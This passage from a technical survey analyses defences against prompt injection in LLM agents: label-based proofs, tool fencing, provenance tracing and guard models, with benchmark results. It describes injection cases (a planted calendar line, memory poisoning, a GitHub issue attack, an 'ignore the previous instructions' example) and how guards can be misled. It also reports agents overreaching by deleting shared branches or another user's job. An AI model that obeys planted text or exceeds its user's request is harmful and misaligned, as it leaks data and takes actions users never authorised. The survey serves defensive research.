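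The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run new code. The proof checker Lean has verified it, and the verified work includes the interpreter that calls the model. A program must use an explicit command to treat an untrusted value as trusted, and a reviewer can find every such command. Another theorem shows that these exceptions preserve the confidentiality guarantee.

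With its label checks always on, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed as many tasks, within the margin of error, as CaMeL did when CaMeL's policy checks were off. The theorem covers only information flows that the labels forbid, so the two successful attacks don't contradict it.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

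Many useful agents reveal private information on purpose. Suppose an assistant replies to any emailed meeting request, whoever sent it, with the user's free times. This assistant violates noninterference, so an engineer who wants to permit the disclosure has to write a rule for what each task may release.

Dongol asks instead what an injection adds. The test compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same reference monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Write leak(A, s₁, s₂) to mean that an outsider can send agent A the same text in two runs and see a difference that depends on whether the secret was s₁ or s₂. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets:

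leak(agent, s₁, s₂) ⟹ leak(reference, s₁, s₂)

The outsider may send the reference agent a different text from the one the assistant receives. Suppose an outsider emails the assistant an injection saying "send your calendar" instead of a meeting request, and the model obeys. The outsider learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed, so the assistant passes. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code too, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

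This test can be too weak. For example, an agent might read an outsider's guess at a secret number and reply whether it is correct. If an injection makes the agent send the number itself, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers there is some guess that would distinguish them through the reference agent. But a single honest reply would have revealed only whether one guess was right. Dongol defines a stricter version, called uniform relative security, that rejects this example by requiring that the text sent to the reference agent not depend on the secret.

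#### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

Dongol uses the test to prove a theorem about a fence, a rule in the monitor that withdraws tools. If the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back, then any plan is relatively secure. Injected calls can come only after that read, so the monitor refuses all of them. The reference agent waits during a refused call, and every other step is the same for both agents, so an outsider sees the same messages from each.

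The proof depends on several conditions:

- The agent can't reach any tool or untrusted source without going through the monitor.
- Each injection the model obeys leads to a single tool call.
- The model may obey at any point, but on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's earlier answers.
- The outsider sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing, and doesn't see refused calls.

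The second condition excludes an injection that changes the agent's stored data. Such an injection could overwrite a value that the plan later sends, which would leak data through a call the fence allows.

The plan needs to withdraw the email tool before the agent reads an untrusted email. If the plan waits until the agent has read both the email and a secret, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool between the two reads is also too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

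Giving a tool back to an agent can undo the protection. An agent that handles one email after another may get its tools back for each new task, and the model can then obey instructions in the previous email if it is still in the context. The agent needs a fresh session that clears everything the model has kept, including any long-term memory. An attack reported in 2024 planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, which ChatGPT loaded into every later conversation.

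A fence protects the private file in the meeting example, but it also stops the assistant from sending the reminder, because the assistant needs to send email after reading the calendar. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't send the reminder either. A builder therefore has to measure utility separately.

#### Approving a call instead of a tool

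A user's approval can let an agent use a tool after it has read untrusted text. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the monitor permits the next email whatever it contains. If the model follows an injected instruction before the plan sends the reply, that approval lets an email with private data go out. The monitor then blocks the reply the user approved, because the approval has already been used.

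Approving the exact call, including its arguments, is safer. The monitor then allows the next email only if it matches the reply the user saw. An injected call to send anything else fails, and an injected copy of the approved reply does no harm beyond sending it early. Dongol proves that this protects the contents and order of messages as long as the model doesn't keep following injected instructions forever.

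Timing can still leak a little information. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call succeeds and sends the message one step earlier than planned. An outsider who can time the steps precisely learns that the two match. For most agents, being able to send the reply outweighs this small leak.

#### Limits of the theorem

The theorem covers only leaks. An injection that makes an agent delete files or pay an outsider can do real damage without revealing anything, so it can fall outside Dongol's definition. Withdrawing the payment tool would still block the payment.

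The theorem also applies only to agents whose plan is fixed before they first read untrusted text. An agent whose model chooses each call as it goes has no plan to give the reference agent, so it needs another way to determine which inputs influenced each call. The theorem also doesn't show that the plan is right. If the model misinterprets the request and writes a plan that sends the file to the wrong person, the reference agent sends it there too.

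Tools that let an outsider reply to the agent are another exception. If the agent sends a query to a search engine the outsider runs, the outsider can read the query and then choose the reply. In Dongol's model, a tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and untrusted content arrives through a separate read.

### When the task is to follow the message

Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as the requests in a manager's email, a bill in a file, or problems strangers report on a software project. If that text is kept out of the plan, the plan is incomplete.

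Such tasks are common in the banking part of AgentDojo. FIDES blocked most of the tasks there that involved reading a file and following its instructions. Costa and colleagues describe these failures as intended. The file might contain an attack, and the labels don't show whether it does.

Dongol discusses a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub. A user asked the agent to look at problem reports on a public project, and one report contained an instruction to publish private data in a proposed change to the project. Removing the agent's tool for proposing changes would have stopped the leak, but the agent might have needed that tool to deal with the reports as the user wanted.

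One way to recover some of these tasks is to trust particular writers. A label can record everyone who may have contributed to a piece of text. When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, the label covers both groups:

writers(x + y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

A policy could then let the agent follow instructions in an email that only the manager wrote. Mail servers can check a sender's address, which helps with the first label. But if the manager has pasted in a customer's message, the software may not detect that the customer is also a writer. Anyone who breaks into the manager's account also gains the manager's authority over the agent.

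Asking the isolated model a narrow question helps when the possible actions are known beforehand. The model could sort each email into "schedule a meeting", "forward" or "do nothing", and the planner would see only the category. This stops an outsider from inventing a new action, but it doesn't limit the harm an available action can do. If the question is whether to pay an invoice, the outsider, who may have written the invoice, only has to get the model to answer "yes".

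Costa and colleagues also mention relabeling a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier has checked it for injections. This would make many more tasks possible, but the agent would be only as safe as the classifier. They warn against weakening the guarantee too much.

For actions that can do serious harm, having the user approve the exact call is the most convincing of these options, as long as people don't get so many requests that they stop reading them. The other controls can make each request easier to judge. When paying a bill, for example, the isolated model could extract the payee and the amount, and ordinary code could check the payee against accounts the user has paid before, leaving the user to approve that exact payment. Someone who tampered with the bill could still inflate the amount, but the money could only go to an account the user already pays, and the user would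 see the amount before approving it.

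## Tracing what led to each action

An agent that chooses its calls one at a time usually has to read some untrusted text before it finishes. The code of an ordinary program shows which values each step uses, but a language model's next call could depend on any part of its context, and the record of the run doesn't show which parts mattered. Software that uses labels to track data can therefore either treat every later call as dependent on everything the model has read or estimate which inputs led to the call.

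Treating everything the agent has read as relevant is safe, but the restrictions accumulate. If the meeting assistant opened the private file an hour ago, FORGE would apply the file's label even to an unrelated reminder. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this label creep. Estimating which information influenced an action can keep the agent more useful, but its safety then depends on the estimate being accurate.

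### How AgentArmor builds its graph

AgentArmor, a system from the technology company ByteDance, estimates. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, treat the record of an agent's run as if it were a program and work out its dependencies:

1. AgentArmor records the prompts, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results.
2. Before a proposed call runs, a language model reads this record. It lists which prompts or results led the agent to choose the tool, and which ones supplied each argument.
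3. AgentArmor draws these links as edges in a dependency graph, whose nodes include the prompts, the results, the tool names and the arguments.
4. A registry adds labels for known tools and data, along with facts the record leaves out. For example, a tool that copies a code repository also creates a folder on the machine.
5. Every remaining node gets its labels from the nodes that lead to it.
6. A checker tests each edge, plus any rules attached to single nodes.

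Integrity and confidentiality can each be low, middle or high. As usual with labels, a node with several sources gets the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality among them. For an edge from u to v, the checker then requires:

integrity(u) ≥ integrity(v) and confidentiality(u) ≤ confidentiality(v)

A node that got its labels in step 5 always passes this test, because its integrity is as low as that of its least trusted source. The test can fail only where the registry fixed a label beforehand, as it might for a payment tool that requires high integrity. The rules on single nodes can be more specific, such as allowing an email to include a file's contents only if the recipient belongs to a privileged group.

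### The meeting reminder as a graph

In a normal run, the user's request leads the agent to choose `read_calendar` and supplies its argument, "Thursday". The request also leads the agent to choose `send_email`, but the calendar entry returned by the first call supplies the recipients and the meeting time in the message. ByteDance's researchers explain their method with a similar example of a reminder. They instruct the tracing model never to name a tool result as the cause of an action if the result only supplied an argument.

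In the injected run, the agent obeys the planted sentence. The entry now leads the agent to choose a tool that opens the private file, and then to choose `send_email`. The stranger's address also comes from the entry, and the attachment comes from the file.

| Part of the email call | Source in the honest run | Source in the injected run |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of `send_email` | User's request (high integrity) | Calendar entry (low integrity) |
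| Recipients | Calendar entry (low integrity) | Calendar entry (low integrity) |
| Attachment | None | Private file (high confidentiality) |

A rule that only trusted text may lead to an email allows the first call and blocks the second. A rule about who may receive the file also blocks the second. But a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source still blocks both. The graph doesn't help with the planted line that asks everyone for their passwords, because the entry supplies part of the message in that run, just as it does in the honest run.

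### What ByteDance measured

On AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while utility without an attack fell from 73% to 72%. In the same comparison, Progent had an attack success rate of 2% and a utility of 64%, and CaMeL had 0% and 48%. ByteDance, which built AgentArmor, ran all of these tests itself and hadn't released its code when the paper came out.

AgentArmor has an important drawback that the utility figure leaves out. It stops the whole task when it raises an alarm, so an outsider who can't steal the file can still keep the user from getting the reminder. Under attack, GPT-4o agents with AgentArmor completed 48% of their tasks on average, and only 28% under one of the strongest attacks.

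Wang and colleagues also tried nine kinds of attack on two models. In the table, the detection rate is the share of otherwise successful attacks that AgentArmor stopped.

| Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AgentArmor | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 4% | 93% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 3% | 85% | 8% |

The 4% looks like a mistake. If 28% of attacks would have succeeded and AgentArmor misses 7% of those, about 2% should get through, which is also the average of the nine separate results. Other figures in the paper are inconsistent too. The ethics section gives a detection rate of 95.75% and 629 test cases, whereas the description of the experiments gives more than 7,000 cases. The inconsistent figures probably come from an earlier version, so a difference of two or three points between AgentArmor and another system isn't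 good evidence that either is better.

The researchers also had a language model judge whether each attack succeeded, with separate grades for partly successful attacks. AgentDojo's own test uses code and counts only complete success, so the attack success rates may differ from those in other studies for reasons unrelated to the defence. The false alarm rate seems to cover runs in which the agent saw planted text and ignored it, so it is weak evidence of how often the defence would interrupt a user in ordinary use. The one-point loss of utility is better evidence of this.

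#### Where it fails

AgentArmor did badly against the "direct" attack, a plain command with no disguise. It detected 40% of successful direct attacks with GPT-4o and 30% with GPT-4o-mini. The damage was small because few direct attacks succeed even without AgentArmor. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 4% to 2%.

When the researchers read through the failures, they found that most occurred because AgentArmor, by default, trusts text the user has told the agent to obey. In one, the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely, and the notice contains the attacker's command. If an engineer turns this default off, AgentArmor catches more attacks but also blocks more honest tasks, because many honest tasks involve following instructions in a file. In these failures, the graph may be perfectly accurate, but it is unclear how much authority the user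 meant to hand over.

Tracing is also slow. A run took about 21 seconds with AgentArmor, compared with 11 with Progent and 47 with CaMeL. Building the graph took 70% of the time and used about 13,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Checking the labels took about one second.

### Hiding whatever didn't matter

Before the agent commits to a call, RTBAS uses a screener to estimate which parts of the context the call needs. It then masks the rest so that the agent's model can't read it, and gives the call the combined labels of the parts that remain. If those labels break the policy, RTBAS asks the user whether to proceed.

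For the reminder, the screener might keep the request and the calendar entry and mask the private file from an hour ago. The reminder then doesn't carry the file's label. If the reminder did need something in the file, the email will be worse, but it can't leak the file, because the model didn't have it. This kind of mistake makes RTBAS only somewhat less useful, whereas it would weaken AgentArmor's protection.

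Masking can't shield the agent from untrusted text that it needs for the task. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a lamington recipe and wants the agent to buy any special ingredients. What the agent buys has to depend on a website, so RTBAS leaves the decision to the user.

They built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the context and picks out the parts that matter for the tool call. The other is a small trained network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much harder an output word would be to predict if a given input word were hidden. A small open model, OPT-125m, can calculate these scores even when a commercial model made the tool call.

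The scores help separate the inputs a tool call depended on from unrelated ones, but not reliably. In 3,424 labelled pairs of inputs and tool calls, most unrelated inputs scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, 14% of the inputs that GPT-4o's calls depended on also scored below 0.2, as did 44% of those for Claude. A cut-off at 0.2 would miss all of these dependencies, which is a good reason to train a network on the scores instead.

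On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy and reduced utility under attack by less than 2%. In a separate test of accidental leaks, it protected secrets as well as an idealised tracker did, and it interrupted the user needlessly in only one task. These results assume that the user reads each question and refuses the bad calls. Planted text might also influence what a model-based screener masks, for example by getting it to hide a message in which the user changed their mind.

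### Auditing a run afterward

Cai and colleagues do their tracing once the run is over. Their auditor, NeuroTaint, starts from each sensitive action and looks for untrusted text that reached it, with the cheapest tests first:

1. It adds a unique code to each untrusted result and looks for that code in later tool arguments.
2. It looks for strings that the result and the argument share.
3. It looks for passages with similar meanings, first against the whole result and then against short pieces of it.
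4. If nothing matches, a model judges whether the agent would have made the same call had the untrusted text been neutral.

The last test checks whether a text influenced an action even though none of its words appear there. For example, a planted "policy" email can make an agent forward a customer's message that contains none of the policy's text. NeuroTaint also saves labels with whatever the agent stores in memory, so it can connect a document from one session to a report written days later.

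To test NeuroTaint, the researchers built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half are designed so that untrusted content influences a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms (92.1% precision, 93.5% recall). It found all 60 flows that left matching strings, 75 of 85 in which the agent had reworded the content, and 37 of 40 in which the content changed only the decision. The false alarms came mainly from arguments on the same topic as the untrusted text or from the model's prior knowledge.

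FIDES reached 50.5% precision and 54.0% recall on the same scenarios. The comparison favors NeuroTaint, because TaintBench covers exactly the kinds of flow NeuroTaint looks for, while FIDES was designed to enforce a policy rather than identify which text influenced an action. An auditor also can't stop a call that has already run, but it can help engineers explain an incident or find which rule was missing.

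### Tracing without a model

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only ordinary code. It requires a description of each tool that lists the arguments the tool uses and the effects it can have. Before a call runs, PACE compares its arguments with the values it has already recorded, including copies of secrets in a standard encoding. If an argument matches, PACE links it to the earlier value and that value's origin. If a path runs from an untrusted or secret value to an unsafe effect, PACE cuts the path, usually by blocking the call. It also checks the call's effects against what the user's request authorises.

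This tracer works by matching values, so planted text can't persuade it. But it misses a secret that the agent has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. The proofs cover only the paths that PACE's graph represents, and the version the researchers tested is less strict than the one the proofs describe, because it can restore a call that the path check blocked if the request check approved it.

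An ablation shows why they might want that. These are the results on a selection of AgentDojo cases, with a Qwen model as the agent:

| Checks in use | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Request check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0% | 65.2% |

The path check stopped every attack by blocking most of the agent's work. The request check also stopped every attack but preserved far more of the work, so tracing could not add any security. Across all the benchmarks in the ablation, Li and colleagues conclude that "the full combination has no demonstrated unique security benefit". Harder attacks might reveal one, because either check alone already stopped all of these. So far, their evidence favours checking what the user authorised over tracing where each value came from.

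Across eight benchmarks and three models, the full PACE system had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons. On AgentDojo, its highest attack success rates were 0% with Qwen, 5.1% with DeepSeek and 8.1% with an OpenAI model, and utility fell by less than three points. In a small search for attacks tailored to PACE, attacks succeeded against none of 30 targets, compared with 21 of 30 for an undefended agent, though with so few targets, the true rate could be as high as 11%. In the ablation's AgentDyn cases, however, the full system halved utility from 66.7% to 33.3%.

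### Actions that nothing supports

Tracing can also catch an agent's own mistakes. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent sends him $30 instead. No outsider was involved, so every integrity label is high and a rule about untrusted text would not flag the payment.

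Their system, ProvenanceGuard, checks whether the context justifies a call. The context here means the user's request, the documentation for the tools, and the earlier calls with their results. For the choice of a tool t, the test is:

there is a subtask s such that s advances the request and t's documented function is relevant to s

Sending money doesn't advance a request to receive it, so the call fails. A second stage checks that each argument comes from the context and suits the request. A third checks that the request has only one reasonable reading. If a user asks an agent to "handle" some payment requests and it starts paying overdue tickets, the tool and the amounts may both be traceable, but the user never said to pay. ProvenanceGuard can block the call so that the user can clarify.

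The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with a model that simply judged whether each action was aligned, and averaged the results over 11 models:

| Measure | Direct judgement | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on misaligned runs, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Error rate on misaligned runs, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

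A version that applied the same definitions in a single step also beat direct judgement, so much of the gain seems to come from asking the model narrower questions. Using separate stages seems to add a further gain, particularly on Agent-SafetyBench. Interrupting 13% of successful runs would still annoy many users.

ProvenanceGuard checks whether evidence supports an action, whereas AgentArmor checks what influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, explains that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it. The planted sentence about the private file does this. But ProvenanceGuard counts earlier tool results as evidence, whoever wrote them, so a stranger's address in an invitation qualifies as a traceable source for a recipient. A builder worried about both overreach and outsiders needs trust labels as well as a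 test for support.

### What a missing edge does

AgentArmor's label rules are strict, but they work on a graph that a model partly guessed. Write E for the set of true influences on a call and Ê for the set in the graph. The rules give their full protection only if:

E ⊆ Ê

An extra edge can only make the labels more cautious, so it may cause a false alarm. A missing edge leaves a source out of the calculation, so the lowest integrity among the remaining sources can only stay the same or rise. If it rises, the rules may allow calls that they would have blocked on the true graph.

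This mistake is easy to make in the meeting example because the user and the planted sentence both asked for an email. If the tracing model attributes the choice of `send_email` only to the user, the choice gets high integrity and passes. The confidentiality rule can still block the call because the attachment traces back to the private file. But if the agent summarises the file in the body of the email instead of attaching it, and the tracing model misses that link too, the call passes every rule and the stranger gets the summary.

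Errors also build up along a chain. Planted text may pass into a note, then a summary, then an email, which makes three links. If the tracer finds each link 95% of the time, independently, it finds all three only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

These calculations treat misses as accidents, but an attacker can try to cause them. AgentArmor's tracing model reads both the planted text and the written reasoning that the text may already have influenced. The AgentArmor paper is inconsistent about this risk. Its review of earlier work calls AgentArmor insensitive to adaptive attacks, but its comparison of tracing methods lists a model judge as unable to withstand them. The limitations section also says that errors in the model's reasoning make attacks possible.

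*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a related kind of judgement can fail badly. It studied a defence that relied on a model to recognise requests for private information. The defence leaked at most 3.0% of private items under the attacks its developers had found, but between 43.8% and 75.6% under three new attacks that disguised the request as something else. The paper's own defence labels data by its source and keeps the conversation out of its one remaining model call. A tracing model can't be fully protected this way, because it has to read the untrusted text to judge whether it affected the action.

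What a missed link costs depends on what the system does with its estimate:

| System | How it finds influence | Effect of a missed link |
|---|---|---|
| AgentArmor | A model reads the record of the run | The rules may approve a harmful call |
| RTBAS | A model or attention scores select the relevant text | The agent loses text it may have needed |
| NeuroTaint | Text matching, then a model's judgement | The audit leaves out a cause |
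| PACE | Declared flows and matching values | The path check may pass a harmful call, which the request check may still block |

RTBAS is the most secure arrangement because it removes the text it guesses is irrelevant, so that text cannot influence the action. Where masking would ruin the task, an engineer can limit the damage from wrong guesses by using exact records wherever they exist. For example, software can record with certainty that a tool opened the private file, so a model only has to judge what the agent did with the contents. The survey by Wang and colleagues recommends noting how each recorded link was produced, which would let engineers apply a stricter rule to guessed links.

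### Testing the edges

An attack success rate doesn't measure whether the graph is accurate. A defence may block an attack because of a false edge, or allow one despite an accurate graph because a rule was missing. To test the edges, an engineer needs runs in which the true influences are known, and should count missed edges and false edges separately. Edges to tool names and edges to arguments also need separate counts, because missing what caused a `send_email` call has different consequences from missing where the meeting time came from.

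It is hard to find cases where the influences on an agent's action are known. TaintBench labels each scenario by what it is designed to produce, which may not match what the agent did. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They attribute the fall to the stronger model refusing some attacks before it reached the sensitive action, which would mean that many of the flows counted as missed never happened.

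A better source of labels is to rerun the agent with one input changed. For an input x and a call a, estimate:

effect(x, a) = P(a, with x in the context) − P(a, with x replaced by neutral text)

A model's choices vary from run to run, so each estimate needs several reruns. The tester should compare each tool call's arguments as well as the tool. If the tester replaced the planted sentence in the injected run, the agent would still send an email because the user asked for one, but it would not send it to the stranger or include the attachment. In NeuroTaint's last test, a model predicts the result of such a change, and reruns would show how often the prediction is right.

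Changing one input at a time misses cases where either of two inputs would have been enough. If two planted messages both tell the agent to send the file, the agent still sends it when either one is removed. The tester then has to remove inputs in combination, and each additional input doubles the number of combinations. Zhong and colleagues note that an earlier tracing method based on this idea needed 16 to 64 extra model calls for each output, even after optimisation. That is too slow for a live agent but practical for a test set.

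To show with 95% confidence that a tracer misses fewer than 1% of harmful links, evaluators need to test it on about 300 such links and find no misses. Some of the test cases should come from people trying to mislead the tracer, because a tracer that rarely misses links from accidental errors may still miss links from text written to hide its influence.

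## Adding a model's judgement where rules cannot decide

A tool call can pass every rule and label check and still not be what the user wanted. For example, the reminder that asks everyone for their passwords passes these checks because only its content is wrong.

An agent that goes beyond its user's request can get past the rules in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. A guard model or a person has to compare such actions with the request to judge them.

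### What the guard reads

Some guards read untrusted text before the agent does. Such a guard could delete the planted sentence from the calendar entry, so the agent would never see it. Filtering the text this way also helps with harms that involve no tool call, such as a biased hotel recommendation. But the guard reads the attacker's words directly, so they may mislead it. It also can't catch an agent that oversteps without any outside text causing it to.

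Other guards read only the user's request and the action the agent proposes. That is enough to catch the request for passwords, because the email's text is an argument of the call that sends it. Anthropic uses this design in its coding agent, Claude Code, where the guard sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they might contain planted text, and the agent's explanations because they might lead the guard to approve a bad call. In Anthropic's tests, putting that material back made the guard worse at catching overreach. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

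A guard with so little context can't check facts. If planted text makes the agent write four o'clock instead of three in a meeting reminder, a guard that can't see the calendar has no way to catch the error. The guard also isn't fully isolated from the attacker, because the agent reads the planted text and then writes the arguments that the guard reads. An attacker could try to make the agent word its message in a way that misleads the guard.

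### When the guard steps in

A guard that can only refuse calls never loosens the other limits, as NVIDIA recommends, but a person still has to approve any call the rules don't decide. A guard that can also approve calls saves the person that work, but any call it wrongly approves will run. Whether such a guard makes an agent safer depends on what it replaces. Claude Code's guard is better than having approval prompts turned off, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse than a person reading every command carefully.

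Checking every action gives the guard a chance to notice harm in routine steps, but each check takes time and may raise a false alarm. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Codex calls a guard only when an action needs to go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which the guard reviewed 720 and refused 7. If it had reviewed all 10,000 and refused the same share, it would have refused about 97. However, the guard never sees harm the agent does inside the sandbox.

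An engineer also has to decide what happens if the guard crashes or takes too long. If the system fails open, it allows actions without review, which keeps the agent working but lets an attacker bypass the guard by overloading it. Failing closed prevents this by blocking unreviewed actions, but the agent can't work during an outage. Codex denies an action if its review times out, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026).

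When Claude Code's guard refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can continue the task by looking for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands over to the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

### PromptArmor: cutting out planted text

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, tested a guard that reads raw untrusted text. (Shi also led the work on Progent.) PromptArmor processes each tool result before the agent reads it:

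1. An ordinary language model, with no special training for the job, decides whether the result contains an injected instruction.
2. If it does, the model copies out the injected text.
3. Ordinary code finds that text in the result and deletes it, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation.
4. The agent receives the rest.

The meeting assistant would get the calendar entry without the planted sentence and could still send the reminder.

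The researchers ran PromptArmor on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four standard attacks. They counted an attacker's goal as reached if any of the four attacks succeeded, which is stricter than averaging their success rates. The false alarm rate in the table is the share of clean tool results that the guard flagged, and the miss rate is the share of contaminated results that it passed.

| Guard model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
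|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

More than half of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 as an agent, but as a guard it missed almost none. An agent and its guard can therefore use the same model without making the same mistakes, probably because looking for an instruction is easier than carrying out a task while ignoring one. This only partly answers NVIDIA's criticism of model judges, because its red team disguised harmful steps as routine work, whereas these attacks include undisguised commands such as "ignore the previous instructions".

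Shi and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open model, with and without reasoning (working through the problem in writing before answering). The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was useless either way: it wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean results without reasoning and missed 75.7% of contaminated ones with it. At 8 billion parameters, reasoning cut the miss rate from 26.6% to 15.8%. At 32 billion, both error rates were close to zero with or without reasoning. A builder should therefore make sure the guard model is large enough before adding reasoning.

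The wording of the guard's instructions can also matter. GPT-3.5 didn't understand the term "prompt injection", and adding a definition cut its miss rate from 60.2% to 15.7% but raised its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 11.2%. The newer models did equally well with different wordings.

The researchers then used an automated tool to search for attacks tailored to PromptArmor, and only 0.34% succeeded. The tool generated variations on attack templates, so the result doesn't show how well PromptArmor would resist skilled human attackers. Shi and colleagues suggest combining PromptArmor with systems such as CaMeL and Progent, but they didn't test a combination. A combination could hardly have shown a benefit against AgentDojo's standard attacks, because the best version of PromptArmor already stopped all of them.

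### LlamaFirewall: two guards together

Meta's LlamaFirewall, which also includes the code scanner CodeShield, has two guards that read different things. PromptGuard 2 is a small trained classifier that scans user messages and tool results for the wording of common attacks. AlignmentCheck uses a large model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, applied both to stored AgentDojo runs from ten models:

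| Guards | Attack success rate | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

These figures show that the two guards tend to miss the same attacks. Of the attacks that succeeded without a guard, PromptGuard missed 43% and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. If their failures were independent, about 7% would get past both. Instead, 10% did, because PromptGuard missed 61% of the attacks that AlignmentCheck missed.

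The two tools' false alarms barely overlapped. PromptGuard alone lowered utility by 0.7 percentage points, AlignmentCheck alone by 4.6, and the two together by 5.1. Adding PromptGuard to AlignmentCheck is still worthwhile, since it prevents more than a third of the remaining attacks and lowers utility by only 0.4 points. Most of the loss comes from AlignmentCheck, which stopped about one in ten ordinary runs that would otherwise have succeeded and also makes the agent noticeably slower.

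Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if either guard raised an alarm at any point in the run. Even an alarm after the harmful call would count as a success, so a live system might do worse. A live agent might also recover from some false alarms, which is impossible in a stored run. The trial covered only one kind of attack. Because both guards are models, the trial doesn't show what a model adds to fixed rules.

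AlignmentCheck relies on the agent's written reasoning, whereas Anthropic removes that reasoning before its own guard makes a decision. Both choices may be right for their purpose, because the reasoning can reveal that an agent has adopted an outsider's goal but can also contain excuses for overreach.

### Chrome's critic and its limits on websites

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks each action proposed by Chrome's browser agent against the user's goal. Google puts fixed limits around the critic. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. If it vetoes an action, the agent makes a new plan, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user.

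The full design also limits which websites the agent can use for each task. The agent can read from one set of sites but can click and type only on another. A gating function that is never exposed to untrusted web content chooses the sites, and Chrome enforces the choice. This prevents information from a bank's site from reaching a shop that has nothing to do with the task. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

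Some of Chrome's checks don't need a model. A web address can carry private data, so when the model writes an address, ordinary code allows only known public ones. Chrome also keeps a list of sensitive sites, such as banking sites, and asks the user before the agent visits one. The agent is meant to pause before it pays for something or sends a message.

The critic can't catch the request for passwords in the meeting reminder if its input describes the email without including the body, though the user might catch it when Chrome pauses before sending. Parker doesn't specify what the description includes.

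Google hasn't published error rates for the critic in its main accounts of the design. Parker gives none, and neither does *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), which describes much the same layers eight months later. Google runs automated attacks against Chrome and pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious flaws in its agent security, but outsiders can't tell from this how much protection the critic adds beyond the limits around it.

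### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses fixed rules to decide which actions its guard must check. The rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any it identifies as broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. Everything else goes to the guard, which first makes a quick decision, erring on the side of blocking, and then uses reasoning to recheck whatever it flagged. A separate probe scans tool results and warns the agent about likely injections.

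Anthropic tested the guard on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real cases in which an agent had overreached, and on invented attempts to leak data:

| Stage | False alarm rate (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

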